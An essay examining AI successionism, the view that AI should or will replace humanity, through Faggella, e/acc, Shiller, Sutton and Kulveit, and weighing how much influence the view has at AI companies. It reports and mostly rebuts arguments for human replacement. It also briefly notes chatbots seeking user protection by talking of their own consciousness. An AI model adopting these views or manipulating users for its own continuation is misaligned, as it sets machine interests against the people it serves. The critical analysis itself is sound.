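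Dan Faggella, an entrepreneur who interviews AI researchers, has done the most to organise discussion of the conditional version. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide how life develops. About 100 people attended a symposium he held in San Francisco, according to a June 2025 *WIRED* report republished in part by the Center for Genetics and Society. Faggella told them that a worthy successor should be conscious and able to keep growing and creating new kinds of value. Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, gave consciousness as a simpler condition in his interview with Faggella for The Trajectory, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*.

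Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and whose members want technology to advance as fast as possible. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, writes under the name Beff Jezos. An e/acc website included the statement "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen named Verdon among the heroes of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, but also wrote there that people will always be the masters of technology.

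Many followers seem to agree with Andreessen or to have given the question no thought. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) distinguishes accelerationists who deny that AI will replace people from "honest extinctionists", who expect it to replace people and want to speed it up anyway. The writer found the deniers oddly uninterested in whether they were right. So someone who calls themselves e/acc may be a successionist or may only want cheaper energy and fewer regulations.

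### Does value depend on species?

The most serious argument for replacement starts from a claim that many philosophers accept, which is that belonging to a particular species does not in itself make a life matter more. A visitor from another planet who could love and suffer would deserve consideration. So, it seems, would a machine that could do the same. Shiller takes this further in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). His argument runs roughly as follows:

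1. If we can make the future much better at little cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do so.
2. We may soon be able to create artificial beings whose lives would be much better than human lives.
3. Humans and these beings would compete for the planet's resources.
4. We should therefore arrange for humanity to die out and leave the resources to them.

Nobody would have to be killed for this to happen. People could live out their lives and have no children.

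The first premise treats creating happy beings as an improvement, just as helping existing ones is. Many people reject that. They think there is a reason to make existing people happy but no comparable reason to create more happy people, and even less reason to end one population in order to start another.

The second premise depends on machines having experiences, and nobody knows how to establish that they do. Alexander notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, which today's AI lacks. He hopes that anything intelligent enough to outcompete people would also be conscious, but he thinks consciousness might be limited to a few ways of processing information. If so, replacing humanity with very capable machines could leave a universe in which nobody experiences anything.

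The third premise seems the weakest. It might be true on a crowded planet, but machines do not need breathable air or farmland, and could live in places that would kill people. If the artificial beings had access to the rest of the solar system, humanity's continued existence would deprive them of almost nothing, and the argument would support creating them but not human extinction.

A successionist might reply that the new beings would matter so much more than people that even a small loss to them would be too great. Eric Schwitzgebel takes this possibility seriously in *Superhuman Moral Standing*. If pleasure and pain are what matter, a machine could deserve far more weight than any human because it could feel far greater pleasure. The same might be true of a machine that could reason far better, if rationality is what matters.

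But a being can have higher standing than others without having a right to take their place. Most people think a human counts for more than a dog, but very few would conclude that humans should let dogs die out so that the food dogs eat could support more humans. If a theory gives one enormous being a claim on everything, many philosophers see that as a reason to doubt the theory.

Sutton makes a related argument about freedom. He said at an event, described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, and he warned against holding them in an inferior position. This is a strong argument about how to treat such systems if they turn out to have interests, but a poor argument against restraint, because deciding not to build a system doesn't enslave anyone.

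### Evolution and inevitability

More than 99% of the species that ever lived are extinct, and humans exist because earlier species gave way. Successionists often suggest that it would be arrogant to expect this process to stop with us. In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), a former believer, still finds part of the case compelling. He sees no physical reason why humans must always be superior to machines, since humans are a kind of organic machine.

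Shapiro is probably right about that, but it only shows that replacement is possible. Evolution also produced parasites that eat their hosts alive, and nobody takes this as a reason to help the parasites. If we can draw any lesson from evolutionary history, it is to fight for survival, since the ancestors of every living species survived long enough to reproduce.

Verdon bases his version on physics. He claims that matter tends to organise itself in ways that capture more energy, that futures in which this happens are more likely, and that e/acc should help the process along. Even if the physics were right, a natural tendency doesn't create a duty to help it along, just as the flow of heat from hot things to cold ones gives nobody a reason to let their house freeze.

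Sutton asks people to "take the point of view of the universe". He sees four great stages in its history, which are dust, stars, life and now designed beings, and he thinks people should be proud to bring about the fourth. As far as anyone knows, the universe has no point of view, and the preference for design over replication is Sutton's own. Someone could reasonably find his picture stirring and feel proud, but other people may care more about their grandchildren.

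Sutton's case that succession is inevitable is more careful. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Each step is plausible, though perhaps less certain than Sutton thinks. If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 41% chance. Restraint requires less unity than the first step assumes. States agreed to stop destroying the ozone layer without a common government. The last step depends on the machines' goals, because intelligence gives power mainly to those who seek it. "Eventually" could mean ten years or five hundred, which makes a great difference to people alive now.

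Even if machines were certain to succeed humanity, that would not make the outcome good. Death is certain too, and people still take care to delay it. Sutton accepts that succession could go well or badly, and says only that people should try to feel positive about it. Patel objected that a future generation of Nazis would be human and still a bad choice of successor. Sutton replied that he thought the current situation was "pretty bad", so he was open to change. Patel answered that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change, and that he would want to know which kind was coming before he supported it.

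Patel's caution seems right, because even if things are bad now, they can still get worse. Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable is also hard to reconcile with his view that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. If no organisation can speak for humanity and the most intelligent beings will take power anyway, it is unclear who would be asked to consent.

### Consent and loyalty

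The simplest objection to replacing humanity is that people haven't consented to it. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that most people want their children to inherit the future. Anyone who wants machines to inherit it instead would have to use force or deception, and neither would make the result legitimate. He also doubts that people alive today have the right to decide this for everyone who might come later.

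Sutton answers that most people have never controlled what happens to the world. They do not decide who has nuclear weapons, and he often feels that, as a citizen, he has no influence over states. This is true, but people usually say it as a complaint. Someone who thinks ordinary people have too little say over nuclear weapons should not want them to have even less say over AI.

To test loyalty to humanity, Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone on Earth and take its resources. The aliens are more advanced than humans, and presumably just as conscious and full of hopes. He bets that even Page would want humanity to defend itself. Alexander thinks a human who resists the aliens is not a speciesist, just as a Native American who did not want English colonists to wipe out their people was not a racist. He would be most willing to accept successors that did not try to take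 over by force.

Some opponents of successionism go further and say they need no theory of value to prefer their own kind. Suppose someone offered to sterilise your family and replace them with people who were kinder, cleverer and happier. You could agree that the newcomers were better in every respect and still refuse. These opponents think that anyone who condemns the refusal on philosophical grounds has misunderstood what it means to care about someone.

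Successionists reply that people are born with other strong preferences, such as a wish to hurt their enemies, and try to overcome them. They add that racists also say they prefer their own kind, and that humans ten thousand years from now may be so different that people today would feel no closer to them than to machines.

Comparing loyalty to humans with racism is a fair warning, but the comparison seems mistaken here. Loving your own children most doesn't entitle you to harm other people's, and refusing to hand over the world to machines that don't exist yet harms no one. Once conscious AI existed, loyalty to humans would be a bad reason to make it suffer, though still a good reason for humans not to die out for its sake.

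The point about distant descendants is harder to answer. One response is that it matters how the change happens. If each generation freely chooses how the next one differs, a species could change beyond recognition without displacing anyone. This is why merging with machines by choice attracts many people who reject the other versions of successionism.

Alexander doubts that merging humans with machines would work as a general solution. Surgeons could have implanted swords or guns in people's arms, but nobody wanted them to, because a tool is more useful if you can put it down. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing. If merged minds go the same way, they might keep up with machines for a few years at most, and people who had chosen to merge would face much the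 same competition as everyone else.

### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit thinks successionism could spread whether or not it is true, because it relieves a painful tension. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it might kill everyone, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Believing that machines are our rightful heirs lets them keep their jobs, stop worrying and even feel heroic. Other feelings also make the belief attractive, such as sadness at becoming obsolete and the wish to be on the winning side of history.

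Arguments for the idea also draw on beliefs that people hold for good reasons. Many people admire those who fought racism, so "don't be speciesist" sounds like the next step. Sutton compares AI to children, whom parents know they must eventually let go. Kulveit adds that chatbots may spread milder versions of the idea, because a chatbot that talks about partnership or its own consciousness can win attention and protection from its users.

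Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, criticised the essay for explaining its opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He said someone could write a similar essay about AI safety, which seems right. People who warn about AI may enjoy feeling that they understand a secret danger, but that isn't evidence about whether the danger is real. Kulveit includes a short list of direct counter-arguments, but he offers no survey or experiment to show that uneasy builders are more likely to become successionists.

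The account is still useful as a warning to the people building AI. Kulveit notices that people tend to move between two claims. The first, that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, is hard to rule out. The second, that the kind likely to happen if nobody prevents it would be good, is much harder to believe. A developer who accepts the first may come to accept the second because it is convenient.

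### How much influence successionists have

By most accounts there are few committed successionists. Shapiro calls them a "growing, but still small" group. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), the journalist Jasmine Sun lists belief in a worthy successor among the motives of people building frontier AI, along with optimism about what AI can do for people and the belief that nobody can stop it. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) warned in May that "AI successionists" could win unless others developed a new humanism. These reports are good evidence that the view exists in San Francisco, but not of how common it is.

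Critch recalled in 2023 that more than 5% of the AI professionals with whom he had discussed human extinction argued that it would be morally acceptable for AI to cause it, and that about another 5% argued that it would be good. These figures come from his memory of conversations with people who were willing to discuss the subject, some of whom may have been arguing for fun. The true share could easily be several times lower, or higher in some circles.

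Larger surveys of AI researchers do not help much, because they measure how likely respondents think a disaster is, not whether they would mind it. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers, whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5%. Grace's team also asked them to divide their probabilities among outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and gave human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. This left no clear way to answer for a successionist who expected machines to replace people and considered that a good outcome.

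The belief that machines should succeed humanity matters more when the people who hold it can act on it. A frontier developer's chief executive and board decide what to train and release, and large shareholders can sometimes replace them. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they are building AI to benefit humanity. Altman's interest in merging with machines is compatible with that aim.

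Page and Musk may be the main exceptions. Page stopped running Google's parent company in 2019, but he and his co-founder Sergey Brin still control roughly half of its shareholder votes. Musk runs xAI. His public statements do not show that he believes machines should inherit the world whatever happens to people, but if he came to believe it, no rival or employee could easily stop him from acting on it.

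The best-known advocates have much less direct power. Faggella's *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* introduces Sutton as a professor who also works at Keen Technologies, an AGI company started by the programmer John Carmack. Keen is not a frontier developer. Faggella has an audience, and Verdon runs a company that designs chips.

There is no public evidence that a frontier developer has trained a model, released one or dropped a safeguard because its leaders wanted AI to replace humanity. The clearest example of that belief affecting a major decision is the founding of OpenAI. Musk, who rejected the belief, has said that his argument with Page was one reason for founding it, because he thought someone who cared about humans should compete with Google. Few people want AI to replace humanity, but the belief may have helped to start a race by frightening Musk.

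Successionists could also matter without being in charge, since a single engineer with the right access could leak a model or ignore a warning. No publicly known leak has had this motive, but companies that screen staff for links to foreign governments may not think to screen them for successionist views.

The belief probably has more influence through arguments that do not mention replacement. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, Sutton says that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control" and urges people to resist them because central authorities may abuse their power. That worry is reasonable, and many people who do not want machines to take over share it. The claim that AI will come whatever anyone does is also useful to companies. The founders of the start-up Mechanize wrote that "the only real choice" was whether to hasten the revolution themselves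 or wait for others to start it. A politician who accepts either argument will oppose restraint, even without a view on whether machines should succeed humanity.

### What would change a successionist's mind

If researchers proved that a planned AI system had a 50% chance of wiping out humanity, most developers would have to admit that they should not build it. A committed successionist would first ask what the system would do afterwards, because that matters more to them than whether humans survive. If it would fill the galaxy with conscious beings who had wonderful lives, they might accept human extinction.

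Evidence about what would replace humanity could change successionists' minds. Alexander describes a machine that kills everyone, then turns everything it can reach into paperclips. It has no art, no philosophy and perhaps no experiences, so successionists have no reason to want it. Proof that a system was likely to become something like this should worry Faggella as much as anyone else.

A calculation shows why someone who would welcome a good successor might still want to go slowly. Suppose a machine civilisation would be worth ten times as much as a human one if its members were conscious, and nothing if they were not. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they would be conscious. Handing over now has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 = 2, compared with 1 for keeping humanity, so replacement looks like a good bet.

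But if research could first settle whether the machines were conscious, people could hand over to them only if they were, and otherwise carry on. The expected value would then be 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8, minus the value lost through delay. On a cosmic scale a century's delay loses very little, so this successionist should be more patient than somebody who hopes that AI will cure their own illness. The result depends on humanity surviving the wait and on research being able to answer the question. The second condition may be harder to meet.

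Competition between companies is also a poor way to choose humanity's successor. Companies train their models to be useful to customers and to beat rivals on tests, and neither aim selects for consciousness or wisdom. Alexander argues that making a successor people could be proud of takes the same work as making one they could trust. Faggella told *WIRED* that his symposium was closer to a campaign to slow AI down than one to get rid of humanity. Rees, who thinks people should step aside for conscious machines, also helped found a research centre at Cambridge that studies how to prevent human extinction.

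Those who think succession is inevitable, or that speed is good in itself, are less likely to support such a delay. Even those willing to wait could not accept every kind of restraint. The 2025 statement on superintelligence would lift its ban only when developers could keep the technology under control. Faggella has no interest in AI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity", so he could support the ban but reject the condition for lifting it.
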